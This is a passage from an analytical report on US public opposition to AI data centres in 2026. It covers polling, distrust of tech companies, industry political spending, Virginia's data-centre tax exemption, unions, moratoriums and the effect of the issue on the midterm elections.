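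Third Way came closest to testing whether people would still oppose data centres without the practical drawbacks. Its earlier poll asked about data centres built "the right way", meaning they would use no water and not pass on electricity costs to other customers. Even then, 43 per cent favoured building them in their state and 41 per cent were against. A slight majority of the focus group was also opposed on those terms.

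Some of the 41 per cent may have accepted the description and objected to something else, such as noise or AI, while others may not have believed it. Sagatelova and Becker favour the second explanation, and participants' comments about industry leaders support it. The group watched Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testify to Congress about the benefits of AI. Most found him unpersuasive, and one said "he's selling his own medicine". Most were still open to new data centres if they believed their communities would get the benefits. Third Way warns that a group of 100 can't represent the whole population.

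Most voters in the Rainey Center's poll wanted Congress to make the technology companies' voluntary pledge on electricity binding. They would have less reason to want this if they trusted the companies to keep the pledge.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) tested a different kind of rule. When the institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent said to keep it out. With AI safety rules attached, 38 per cent did. Safety rules for AI models would not reduce a data centre's noise or water use, so concerns about property or the cost of living cannot explain the 19-point fall. Fear of AI can explain it, as can a wish for somebody to supervise the companies. The wording may account for part of the fall, since "no rules" makes almost anything sound bad.

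Sponsors of this research tend to find a cause that suits the solution they favour. Third Way wants more data centres and finds that opposition comes from a lack of trust, which companies could repair. The AI Policy Institute studies AI regulation and finds that AI rules would reduce opposition. The Rainey Center says the opposition rests on misinformation, which it then corrects in its own messages. These results are not necessarily wrong, but each poll mainly tested the cause its sponsor had in mind.

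Academic research has not settled how much of the opposition comes from distrust of politics and Big Tech. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, calls research on public opinion about data centres limited. It interprets earlier polls as showing "conditional acceptance" that depends on costs, benefits and local context. One of those polls, from 2025, found that 45 per cent of people expected a data centre to be good for their community. The poll came from Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment to data centres, and is too old to reflect opinion in late 2026.

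A single survey that varied the company, the size of the benefits and whether a court could enforce them would be a better test. Heering and Voeten's *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support for Data Centers* used a similar method in Germany, showing people hypothetical projects with different features. An American version could show how much of the opposition disappears when promises are made legally binding.

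### Whom do people trust?

Distrust is widespread enough to matter. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that 64 per cent of Americans thought the country was rigged for the elite, as did more than two-thirds of swing voters. Grist cites a survey in which 7 per cent of voters trusted the chief executives of technology companies to make decisions that affect their lives. Alex Beauchamp of the campaign group Food and Water Watch told Grist that nobody could name the head of Exxon Mobil, but that technology companies' heads were "real, actual villains to a lot of people".

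Neither party benefits much from this. When the Rainey Center asked which party voters trusted more on data centres, each got 38 per cent. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) had voters choose, from random pairs, whom they would trust more to protect communities from data centres. They chose their own governor in 66 per cent of the pairs that included one. Democrats in Congress won 48 per cent, the Trump administration 44 per cent and Republicans in Congress 43 per cent. (These figures measure trust relative to the other choices. An option that people trusted about as much as the rest would win half its pairs.)

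People are less hostile to government in general than the word "distrust" suggests. They trust officials more when those officials are closer to them, which may be why so many opponents ask for local control. But local officials quickly lose that advantage when they sign non-disclosure agreements.

### The charge that both parties serve the industry

Cooper (2026), in *Big Tech Crashes Headlong Into American Democracy*, bases his case against the Republicans on a 2025 vote. All but five House Republicans voted for a version of Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. Cooper says the ban would have extended to data centres. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill but later objected to the ban.

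A vote for a huge bill is weak evidence of what a politician thinks about one clause in it. The Senate's vote on the clause itself is better evidence, and senators removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. If the industry controlled both parties, more senators would have voted to keep the ban.

Democrats have also helped developers. New Mexico's Democratic-controlled state government approved the emergency well for Project Jupiter. It may not matter much to a farmer like Rodriguez that Republicans in Washington are more enthusiastic about the industry.

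The industry has given money to both sides. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. The group reported raising $125 million in 2025 and has one affiliate supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans. Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Meta later set up its own super PACs for state elections.

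AI companies differ in what they want from politicians. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour stronger AI safeguards. (It is a different organisation from the pollster Public First.) Leading the Future opposes separate state AI laws.

These donations are good evidence that AI companies and their investors want influence in both parties, but much weaker evidence about why any particular data centre got its permits. The super PACs have concentrated on rules for AI itself, and the county supervisors and township board members who make most rezoning decisions seldom receive that kind of money. A local government is more likely to approve a project because it wants the tax revenue or fears a lawsuit, as Saline Township's board did. Still, a resident who sees technology executives giving millions to politicians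 has reason to doubt that those politicians will be tough on the executives.

### Left and right versions of the same distrust

Writers on the left usually describe a concentration of wealth and corporate power. Cooper calls the industry's leaders "AI oligarchs", and Quart uses similar language. In this account, companies take land, electricity and tax breaks from ordinary people, and the profits go to a few billionaires. These writers propose limiting what the companies can do or sharing out what they earn.

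Opponents on the right more often complain that distant elites are making decisions for people who never agreed to them. Greene's defence of the states' powers and HumansFirst's appeal to liberty both fit this pattern. But the left and right share some vocabulary. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also attacks "oligarchs" in Silicon Valley and accuses them of wanting a kind of feudalism run by technology companies.

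Surveillance could be another shared fear. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, and people were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69 per cent expected harm and 6 per cent expected benefits. But this fear may not drive the opposition to data centres. In ITIF's poll, supporters of data centres for storing government data outnumbered opponents by 11 points, while data centres for training AI had slightly more opponents than supporters. If people mainly saw data centres as places for the government to keep files on them, the ones for government data should have been less popular than the ones for AI.

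Third Way's focus group was a small test of how compatible the two versions are. Participants watched Tucker Carlson argue with Kevin O'Leary, an investor who is building a data-centre campus in Utah. O'Leary said it would create 2,000 long-term jobs and 10,000 in manufacturing and construction. Carlson asked whether 2,000 permanent jobs in Utah could justify what AI might do to workers elsewhere. The group overwhelmingly sided with Carlson, including many people who called themselves Democrats or liberals. One of the more liberal participants, who rarely agreed with Carlson, said "I'm with him all the way on this one".

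They were agreeing with an argument about jobs that a union organiser could have made. A clip of Carlson arguing for less regulation or more gas power might have divided them. The two sides agree in outline on a few remedies. Bove notes that both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump have expressed support for some form of sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund that would give Americans a share of the money made from AI. Annenberg found that 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many of those Republicans presumably distrust the federal government on other subjects, but would still rather have it supervise technology companies than let them supervise themselves.

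## What is the case for building data centres, and who makes it?

Few businesses pay a county as much tax as a data centre while using so few public services. Its computers are very valuable, and its small staff sends few children to the local schools. Chris Clark, who heads Georgia's chamber of commerce, told Mathur and Sharma that this suits rural areas especially well. One of the world's largest data centres is being built where he lives, and he expects it to add more taxable property value than all the county's residents combined.

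Some local officials want the money data centres bring because they fear decline. OpenAI plans a $15 billion site in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The mayor, Ted Neitzke, said the thought of getting no development kept him awake, as did what that would do to the roads and his old high school. In Coweta, Oklahoma, the city manager expects the school district to benefit most from a data centre.

President Trump has said he would "absolutely want" a big data centre if he were a mayor or governor, because the jobs and taxes were both "enormous", Levy reported. He is right about the taxes in some places, but large numbers of permanent jobs are much rarer.

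Support, like opposition, crosses party lines. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, has been enthusiastic about data centres. In Virginia, which has a Democratic government and more data centres than any other state, Republican state senator Glen Sturtevant asked Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, to stop all new development, but she left the decision to local officials, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. Other governors have become less supportive. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025 but tightened the rules a year later. Greg Abbott of Texas used to promote data centres but later said the companies had "dug their own grave".

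### What Loudoun County gets

Loudoun County, Virginia, is the strongest example for the tax argument. Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, reported that the county expected $1.3 billion from data centres this year, or roughly $3,000 per resident. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that data centres provide almost 40 per cent of the county's tax revenue. The money has paid for schools and roads, and over the past decade the county has cut property taxes by about 30 per cent.

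Much of this comes from an annual tax on equipment. Blue Ridge Leader, a local newspaper, reports a rate of $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, compared with $0.805 for land and buildings. A company with computers assessed at $1 billion therefore owes $41.5 million a year. But computers lose value quickly, so the revenue falls unless companies replace them or the county approves more data centres. The county's supervisors have just paused new data centres, which makes the revenue harder to maintain.

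The county has set money aside in case tax revenue from data centres falls, though not enough for a large fall. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* describes a reserve fund that should hold 10 per cent of a year's data-centre tax revenue. The contribution proposed in that budget would bring the fund to about $128 million. If data-centre revenue dropped by a fifth, the fund would cover the gap for about six months.

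Some residents want to reduce the dependence before that happens. *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an analysis by the local civic group Loudoun Coalition, calculates that data centres provide 45 per cent of local taxes and 69 per cent of the latest increase. The group wants the county to slow its spending and use the "excess" to avoid new debt. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher, told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop data centres. That is far less than her household's share of the existing data-centre revenue, but stopping new data centres would not immediately remove that revenue.

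Other counties are using the money to hold down residents' taxes. Louisa County, in rural Virginia, has cut its personal property tax rate and may offer homeowners rebates, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*. Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, a county supervisor's newsletter, reports that Prince William County raised its rate on computer equipment to $4.50 while lowering the rate on property. Clark (2026), in *Fulton's 2027 budget rides data center wave*, reported that Fulton County, Georgia, based its proposed $1.48 billion budget on an unchanged tax rate.

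### What Virginia gives up

Virginia does not charge sales tax on most equipment that data centres buy if the operator promises a minimum investment and number of jobs. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives the cost of this exemption and the jobs that operators reported. It has no breakdown by county, so the public cost per job in Loudoun is unknown. The last two rows below show the statewide cost of the exemption per reported job.

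| Virginia, by fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $32.0 billion | $48.6 billion |
| Sales tax forgone | $1.29 billion | $1.94 billion |
| New jobs at data centres | 1,197 | 1,610 |
| All jobs at data centres | 7,955 | 9,395 |
| Tax forgone per new job | $1.08 million | $1.21 million |
| Tax forgone per job, new or existing | $162,000 | $207,000 |

More than a million dollars per job would be very poor value if the aim were to create jobs. The department also estimates that data centres supported 22,107 jobs elsewhere in Virginia's economy in 2025, which would lower the figure to about $62,000 per job of any kind. But that estimate comes from a model, and nobody independently checked the operators' reports. Data centres benefit a county far more through the tax they pay than through the jobs they provide. Even if all 9,395 data-centre jobs were in Loudoun, the county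 would be collecting about $138,000 in tax for each one.

Opponents told Sowers that the exemption cost much more than the property taxes brought in. The statewide exemption is larger than Loudoun's revenue, but it also covers data centres in other counties. The more serious problem is that Virginians in counties without data centres help to pay for Loudoun's low taxes. Most of the forgone sales tax would have gone to the state, while localities collect about two-thirds of the revenue that data centres generate.

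Whether Virginia loses money overall depends on how many data centres would have come anyway. The department expects the investments of 2024 and 2025 to generate $5.3 billion in state and local tax by 2029, and the exemption waived $3.2 billion in sales tax on them. Without the exemption, Virginia would have collected both kinds of tax, but only from the data centres that still came. In 2019 the state legislature's audit agency, JLARC, estimated that 90 per cent of the investment would have gone elsewhere. If so, Virginia would have collected only about $860 million without the exemption.

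The department estimates the exemption's net benefit at about $1.3 billion. That seems too low, because the department counts the forgone tax twice, first by subtracting it from what Virginia will actually collect and then by including it in what Virginia would collect without the exemption. By the simpler comparison above, state and local governments together gain from the exemption unless more than about 62 per cent of the investment would have come anyway. For the state budget alone, the threshold is roughly 35 to 40 per cent.

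The argument therefore depends on the 90 per cent estimate, which predates the AI boom. JLARC has since produced an estimate as high as 100 per cent. But developers now care most about finding electricity, and The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group that criticises the exemption, points out that five companies received 82 per cent of the benefit. Companies that already own large campuses in Virginia can't easily leave. The institute also says that in 2016 officials expected the exemption to cost $56.6 million in 2021. The 2025 cost was about 34 times that, not 900 times as the institute mistakenly states.

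Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reports that data centres received more than half of Virginia's economic development incentives over ten years. JLARC's slides list options for legislators that include extending the state's data centre tax exemption, letting it expire and attaching new conditions. In 2026 the state Senate proposed a budget that would end it. Keith Martin of the Virginia Chamber of Commerce objected that ending the exemption could make every industry doubt that Virginia is a reliable partner.

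Martin has a point about companies that invested because of a promise. But much of the value of one state's exemption comes from other states offering one too. If they all ended their exemptions together, developers would have less reason to move, and the states could collect more tax from nearly the same data centres. Some governors have already halted exemptions for new projects, and Abbott wants to end Texas's, which costs more than $1 billion a year.

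### Are Oracle's promises realistic?

Oracle told Weissert and Montoya Bryan that Project Jupiter in New Mexico would generate $4.7 billion in taxes, apparently over 15 years, and create more than 7,000 construction jobs and 1,500 long-term ones. There are few published results from finished projects of this size. Virginia's accounts are the closest comparison, though they cover many sites and their tax figure is also partly a forecast.

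| | Project Jupiter, Oracle's estimates | Virginia, investments of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $165 billion | $80.6 billion |
| Tax generated | $4.7 billion, apparently over 15 years | $5.3 billion by 2029 |
| Tax as a share of investment | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| New long-term jobs | 1,500 | 2,807 |
| Investment per new job | $110 million | $29 million |

Oracle's tax estimate for New Mexico looks believable but not generous. Relative to the investment, Oracle is promising less than half the return that Virginia reports, and New Mexico would wait about three times as long for it.

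The job estimate is more doubtful. A staff of 1,500 at one complex would equal about a sixth of the workforce that all the participating operators reported across Virginia. JLARC found that most completed projects that received Virginia grants met their investment goals, but only slightly more than a quarter met their job goals. Those projects came from many industries, so the finding is a reason for caution about Oracle but not a forecast.

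Data centres provide construction work, but it is temporary. Louisiana's economic development agency told Mathur and Sharma that Meta's project in Richland Parish would bring $1.3 billion in construction wages and nearly $1 billion in tax over five years. Some of the money has already reached local people, which is easier for sceptical residents to believe than a forecast of jobs. Curi (2026), in *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand*, mentions $50,000 bonuses for teachers that followed the building of the data centre.

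### China and the value of AI

Many of the benefits go to people who live nowhere near a data centre, such as those who use a chatbot to write software or understand a medical bill. A town board has little reason to count those benefits, so it may refuse a data centre that would do more good than harm overall. This is a decent argument for compensating towns generously. But a town that wants the tax revenue also has little reason to count the harm if AI puts people elsewhere out of work.

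The Trump administration sees data centres as critical to beating China in AI, according to Levy. It is helping companies connect to power plants, and wants to turn Cold War uranium enrichment plants into sites for data centres and power generation. The reasoning is that if the United States slows construction and China does not, American companies will train fewer powerful models and have less capacity to run them, including for the armed forces.

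Competition with China is a reason to build data centres somewhere in the United States, but not in any particular township. If one county turns a developer away and the next accepts it, China gains very little. The argument is much stronger against the national moratorium that Bernie Sanders wants, or against hundreds of local refusals at once. After the midterms, analysts quoted by Curi thought about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2028 was at risk of delay. Even a year's delay could matter if the two countries are close in AI, although chips and researchers matter too.

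The argument about competing with China is unlikely to persuade opponents who fear AI itself, because they want to avoid a faster race. A homeowner in Ashburn who has no complaint about AI could accept the argument and still ask for the data centre to be built somewhere else.

### Unions on both sides

The building trades are the industry's most useful allies. National union leaders told Levy that their membership was growing faster than they had ever seen, and local branches are rushing to recruit apprentices. Union members often come to crowded council meetings to answer complaints, which technology executives rarely do. A neighbour who needs the work is probably a more convincing advocate than a company lobbyist. Companies are helping to pay for training, and in August Meta announced a programme with North America's Building Trades Unions (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta partners with North America's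 Building Trades Unions*).

Kenneth Cooper, president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, argues that blanket bans would threaten "good middle-class jobs". Mike Gage of the Nebraska AFL-CIO made much the same case in Murdock. Other unions are more worried about AI replacing workers. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want to require a safety operator in driverless taxis and lorries. The AFL-CIO has pushed states to restrict AI that monitors workers.

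These positions can coexist, because an electrician may build a data centre this year and a driver may lose work years later to the software it runs. Arthur Wheaton, who studies labour at Cornell University, told Bomey that "there is no single voice for labor". *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides but suggests that construction unions could use their position to demand that AI companies protect jobs. In November the labour organiser Stephen Lerner urged unions to oppose the industry outright in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

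Supporters of data centres also include some unusual allies. In *Even Unions Are Recognizing That AI Data Centers Are America's Future*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) praised unions for supporting construction.

### What critics say about the opposition

Conservative and pro-growth critics, including the Rainey Center, often accuse opponents of spreading misinformation. *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* (Rosen, 2026), a Washington Examiner article, treats the dispute as part of a larger fight over AI. The critics are right about some claims. Campaigners did repeat an estimate of water use in Texas that was probably about double the true figure, and data centres do not threaten the national food supply. But capacity prices in the PJM region have risen, and opponents can fairly reply that companies that hide their water and power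 figures have helped the bad estimates spread.

Another criticism is that rejecting a data centre achieves nothing because the project moves elsewhere. Project Blue, for example, carried on outside Tucson's limits after the city council rejected it. People nearby may then get the effects of a data centre without the tax revenue or the conditions they could have negotiated.

Opponents have two good replies. The first is that moving a noisy building away from homes is a success for the people who live in them, even if it does nothing for the climate or the national demand for power. The second is that refusals improve the terms for everyone else, because a developer that has lost several votes has more reason to pay for its own power lines or offer money to the next town. The industry's behaviour after the midterms fits the second reply fairly well.

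### The campaign to win people over

Trump has admitted that data centres need "a little public relations help", which the industry already pays for. Since 2024 the Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, has set up groups in eight states with names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Their advertisements promise "good-paying jobs". Moore (2026) reports in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, written for the investigative site Sludge, that in five states the advertisements had received nearly 54 million YouTube views.

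Build American AI, a nonprofit with links to the super PAC Leading the Future, joined the push for data centres on 31 August with about $50 million. It planned to start with advertising and local organising in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Curi (2026) reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* that the group was also starting a super PAC to support state and federal candidates. The group praised Abbott's policy of making companies pay for what they use, so even the industry's advocates were by then endorsing some of the opposition's demands. Moore adds that the group had spent more than half a million dollars earlier in the year on a list of followers, which could make it look like a popular movement.

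Four weeks later, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data-centre company QTS launched the American Infrastructure Alliance with five building-trades unions. The American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) calls itself the first nationwide coalition of labour and business on the issue. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the alliance would begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. The alliance hopes to head off moratoriums by agreeing on standards with state and local officials in 2027.

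The alliance's own poll in Ohio found that 67 per cent of people had an unfavourable view of data centres and 18 per cent a favourable one. The result reversed when the pollsters described data centres that pledged to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. As in the Rainey Center's poll, respondents did not hear opponents' arguments.

The advertising shows little sign of having worked. In August, after two years of the Data Center Coalition's campaign, Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* (2026) reported that support had collapsed in every demographic group. On 5 October, *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026) put opposition to new data centres at nearly two-thirds. In November, voters backed restrictions in 43 of 44 ballot measures. Rasmussen's poll later that month found more support than most polls,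 but one poll is weak evidence of a recovery. Opinion might have been worse without the advertisements, and the two newer groups had only a few weeks to campaign before the election. Nobody seems to have compared similar places with and without the advertisements.

Companies have since emphasised money more. Amazon has set aside $1 billion over five years for communities with its data centres. Two days after the election, OpenAI published a plan for data centres, which it now calls "compute campuses", with tens of millions of dollars for free school lunches, parks and emergency services. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Curi that the new name was meant to "provoke that conversation" about what communities get. Some policymakers called it a gimmick. A Senate report the month before had found that large technology companies were still seeking billions in tax breaks and still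 using NDAs.

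## What has the opposition won, and what could split it?

By late November 2026, opponents of data centres had won nearly every local vote on the subject that year, and most of the governors elected that month had promised stricter rules. The opponents have probably stopped fewer data centres than the headlines suggest. They also haven't agreed on what they want instead, and winning elections makes it harder to put off deciding.

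### Projects blocked and delayed

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same months. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy that publishes a free summary and sells the project-level data.

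The summary does not define "blocked" or "delayed" or give a separate total for each, though the two outcomes are very different for neighbours. In ordinary use, a blocked data centre has lost an approval it needs or been withdrawn by its developer, while a delayed one is still being pursued but is behind schedule. The project's first report, which ran to March 2025, classed $18 billion of its $64 billion total as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. If the proportions were similar in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of data centres that quarter and delayed the rest.

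A blocked project can come back, as the ones in Saline Township and Tucson did after local officials voted against them. A count of blocked projects taken the day after either vote would have included one that later returned.

The dollar totals also depend on a few enormous projects. The 75 projects in the count averaged about $1.7 billion each, whereas Project Jupiter in New Mexico has a budget of $165 billion. Jupiter's builders went without well water for a few weeks, and if Data Center Watch counted that as a delay, Jupiter alone would add more than the whole first-quarter total.

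For the same reason, it is hard to see a trend in the quarterly figures. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) put that quarter's total at $98 billion, while TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) gives $156 billion for all of 2025. Unless Data Center Watch later revised the first figure, the other three quarters of 2025 came to only $58 billion. So the quarterly total jumped in the spring of 2025, fell back, and jumped again. Data Center Watch calls the latest rise a structural shift rather than a passing spike. One quarter can't establish that, but New York's moratorium, the July protests and the midterms, which all came after the count ended, make it more plausible.

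Local opposition is seldom the only thing holding a project up. Developers wait years for grid connections, turbines and transformers, and they announce more data centres than they build. If a county turns down a developer that had no power supply, the opponents may get credit for stopping a project that was never going to open on time. A company that drops a project because it lost its customer may also blame local opposition instead.

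Some developers sue instead of leaving. TechRadar reports that AI companies are now filing lawsuits to fight the opposition, with some early success. A lawsuit can succeed without a trial, as Saline Township's settlement showed.

### Pauses, bans and permission from voters

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no end date. Some places have chosen to let data centres go ahead only if voters agree.

| Place | What the limit does | How long it lasts |
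|---|---|---|
| New York State | Pauses state environmental permits for large data centres | Up to a year from 14 July 2026 |
| Texas | Pauses projects waiting to join the state's grid | While officials audit them |
| Maine | Would have stopped new data centres of 20 MW or more | Until 2027, but the governor vetoed it |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | Supervisors take no action on data centres or substations | 12 months |
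| Cass County, Nebraska (which includes Murdock) | Moratorium on data centres | 12 months |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centres that use more than 25 MW | No end date |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voters must approve tax incentives | No end date |

New York's pause works only through state environmental permits, so a data centre that already has them can presumably go on building.

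The thresholds in Maine and Ohio are low enough to include any large AI campus and high enough to exclude most other businesses, which seldom need more than 3 MW.

A one-year pause may do little harm to a developer, because connecting a large site to the grid usually takes longer than that and the developer would have been waiting for power anyway. The pause matters more if officials use the year to write rules the developer can't meet, or if voters replace the officials before it ends.

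Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature passed the bill, LD 307, in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Mills, a Democrat, had wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. The bill would also have set up a council to study data centres' effects on the grid and electricity prices. The idea may well return, because Mills's successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

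Many of the local limits are in Republican territory. Ohio, which Trump won by 11 points in 2024, had 125 local moratoriums before the midterms (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Cass County, Nebraska, is also solidly Republican. Outright bans also exist in more Democratic places, such as Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles.

### Officials who lost their seats

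Data centres became a political issue in Prince William County, Virginia, three years before they did in most of the country. In 2022 residents began recall petitions against two county supervisors over the Digital Gateway, a data centre project. They were Pete Candland, a Republican who had agreed to sell his home to a developer as part of the project, and Ann Wheeler, the Democrat who chaired the board. Candland resigned that December, and another Republican who opposed the project won his seat. In June 2023 Wheeler lost the Democratic primary to Deshundra Jefferson, who also opposed it.

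Voters in each party had replaced a supporter of the Digital Gateway with an opponent from the same party, but the outgoing board still approved the project in December 2023, weeks before Jefferson took over. A judge stopped the project in 2025 by voiding the approval because the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, replaced four sitting council members in 2026 with challengers who had campaigned against data centres.

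On 7 April, residents of Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 12,000, voted to require a public vote on future tax incentives. This appears to have been the country's first referendum against data centres, according to Katzenberger (2026), in *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*. The result came too late to affect the OpenAI site that had provoked it. Krawczyk (2026), in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, fairly describes it as a new hurdle for development, since a developer that doesn't need a tax break could still build.

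By 11 August voters elsewhere had settled three more local measures. All four results favoured tighter limits, Ballotpedia (2026) found.

### The ballot measures of 3 November

On midterm election day, voters decided 41 more local measures and favoured limits in 40 of them, or in 43 of 44 by another count. Not all were strictly about data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) includes a Kansas measure against large battery storage systems.

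Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, and the four cities with a 25 MW limit. All seven measures in Illinois went against data centres, though some were advisory and do not bind officials.

In Janesville, Wisconsin, any project worth more than $450 million on the site of a closed General Motors plant now needs voters' approval under an initiative, according to Ballotpedia. The initiative targeted a proposal by the developer Viridian Partners for an $8 billion, 800 MW campus of 11 buildings. Viridian could still build the campus, but it would have to win a referendum first.

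The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres. Applied Digital began building a large campus there in 2025. The vote alone doesn't show whether residents had got used to the campus or disliked extra reviews for any industry.

A record of 40 out of 41 exaggerates how united the country is, because opponents chose where many of the votes took place. A group that can collect enough signatures to get on the ballot probably already has a lot of support. Wilmington, Ohio, is a better test, since city leaders asked voters to rezone four parcels for data centres. About 80 per cent of voters rejected all four, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

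The Ohio results are some of the best evidence that Republicans oppose data centres when they vote on one. Ruddock names Urbana among the places where more than 70 per cent of voters supported the ban. Urbana is the seat of Champaign County, where over 70 per cent voted for Trump in 2024. If the city's voters resembled the county's, well over half of its Trump voters must have backed the ban, even if everyone else did too.

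Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, helped ten cities and villages add limits on data centres to their charters. In Ohio, a council can't repeal a charter amendment without another public vote, so these limits should last even if public anger fades.

The group's larger aim, a statewide constitutional amendment to ban data centres that need 25 MW or more, is harder to reach. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which came to about 413,000 after 2022. The large numbers of people who voted against data centres in 2026 contributed to a record turnout, which raised the number of signatures needed, as Kasler (2026) points out in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*.

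### Did data centres help Democrats win?

Democrats took control of Congress and won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Many of the winners had attacked data centres. Sherrod Brown, who beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio, called Husted "the face of data centers". James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end the state's tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa, the state's new governor, had demanded a moratorium. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won the governorship of Georgia, had called for a pause.

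Candidates plainly thought the issue mattered. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

It is unclear whether opposition to data centres changed the election results. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the network's exit polls, in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor, but they were not the most important issue. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. This does not show that the issue won Democrats votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, and many of these opponents would have voted Democratic anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but still voted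 mainly for Republicans.

There were many other reasons for Republicans to lose. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes voters as exhausted by Trump, and inflation was a leading concern. Data centres are very difficult to separate from inflation as an issue, because a candidate who talks about electricity bills is talking about both.

The evidence for crediting data centres with the Democrats' success is fairly weak. In the Talking Points Memo article, four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst suggest that Republicans' links to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the defeat, which is a more cautious claim than the headline makes. Their main evidence is an August survey in which 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed a local data centre. That shows the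 issue could have helped Democrats, especially among independents, but not that it did.

An exit poll for Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power campaigns on the issue, and voters can prefer a party's position without voting because of it. Still, the two parties were level on trust in the Rainey Center's earlier poll, so if both polls are roughly right, Democrats gained a lot of ground during the campaign.

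Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his promise to fight data centres was critical to his win. He said ranchers everywhere had raised fears about water with him. Tucker is a good source on what ranchers said, but Democrats won across the state that year, so he can't easily know which promise won him the election.

Georgia is a slightly clearer case because its Public Service Commission regulates electricity companies, which puts data centres and power bills close to the centre of its members' work. Democrats won two of the five seats in 2025, and *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) linked that result partly to data centres. They won a third seat in 2026 and now control the commission for the first time since 1996. But voters may have been angry about bills that had gone up for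 other reasons, so it would be wrong to attribute the wins entirely to data centres.

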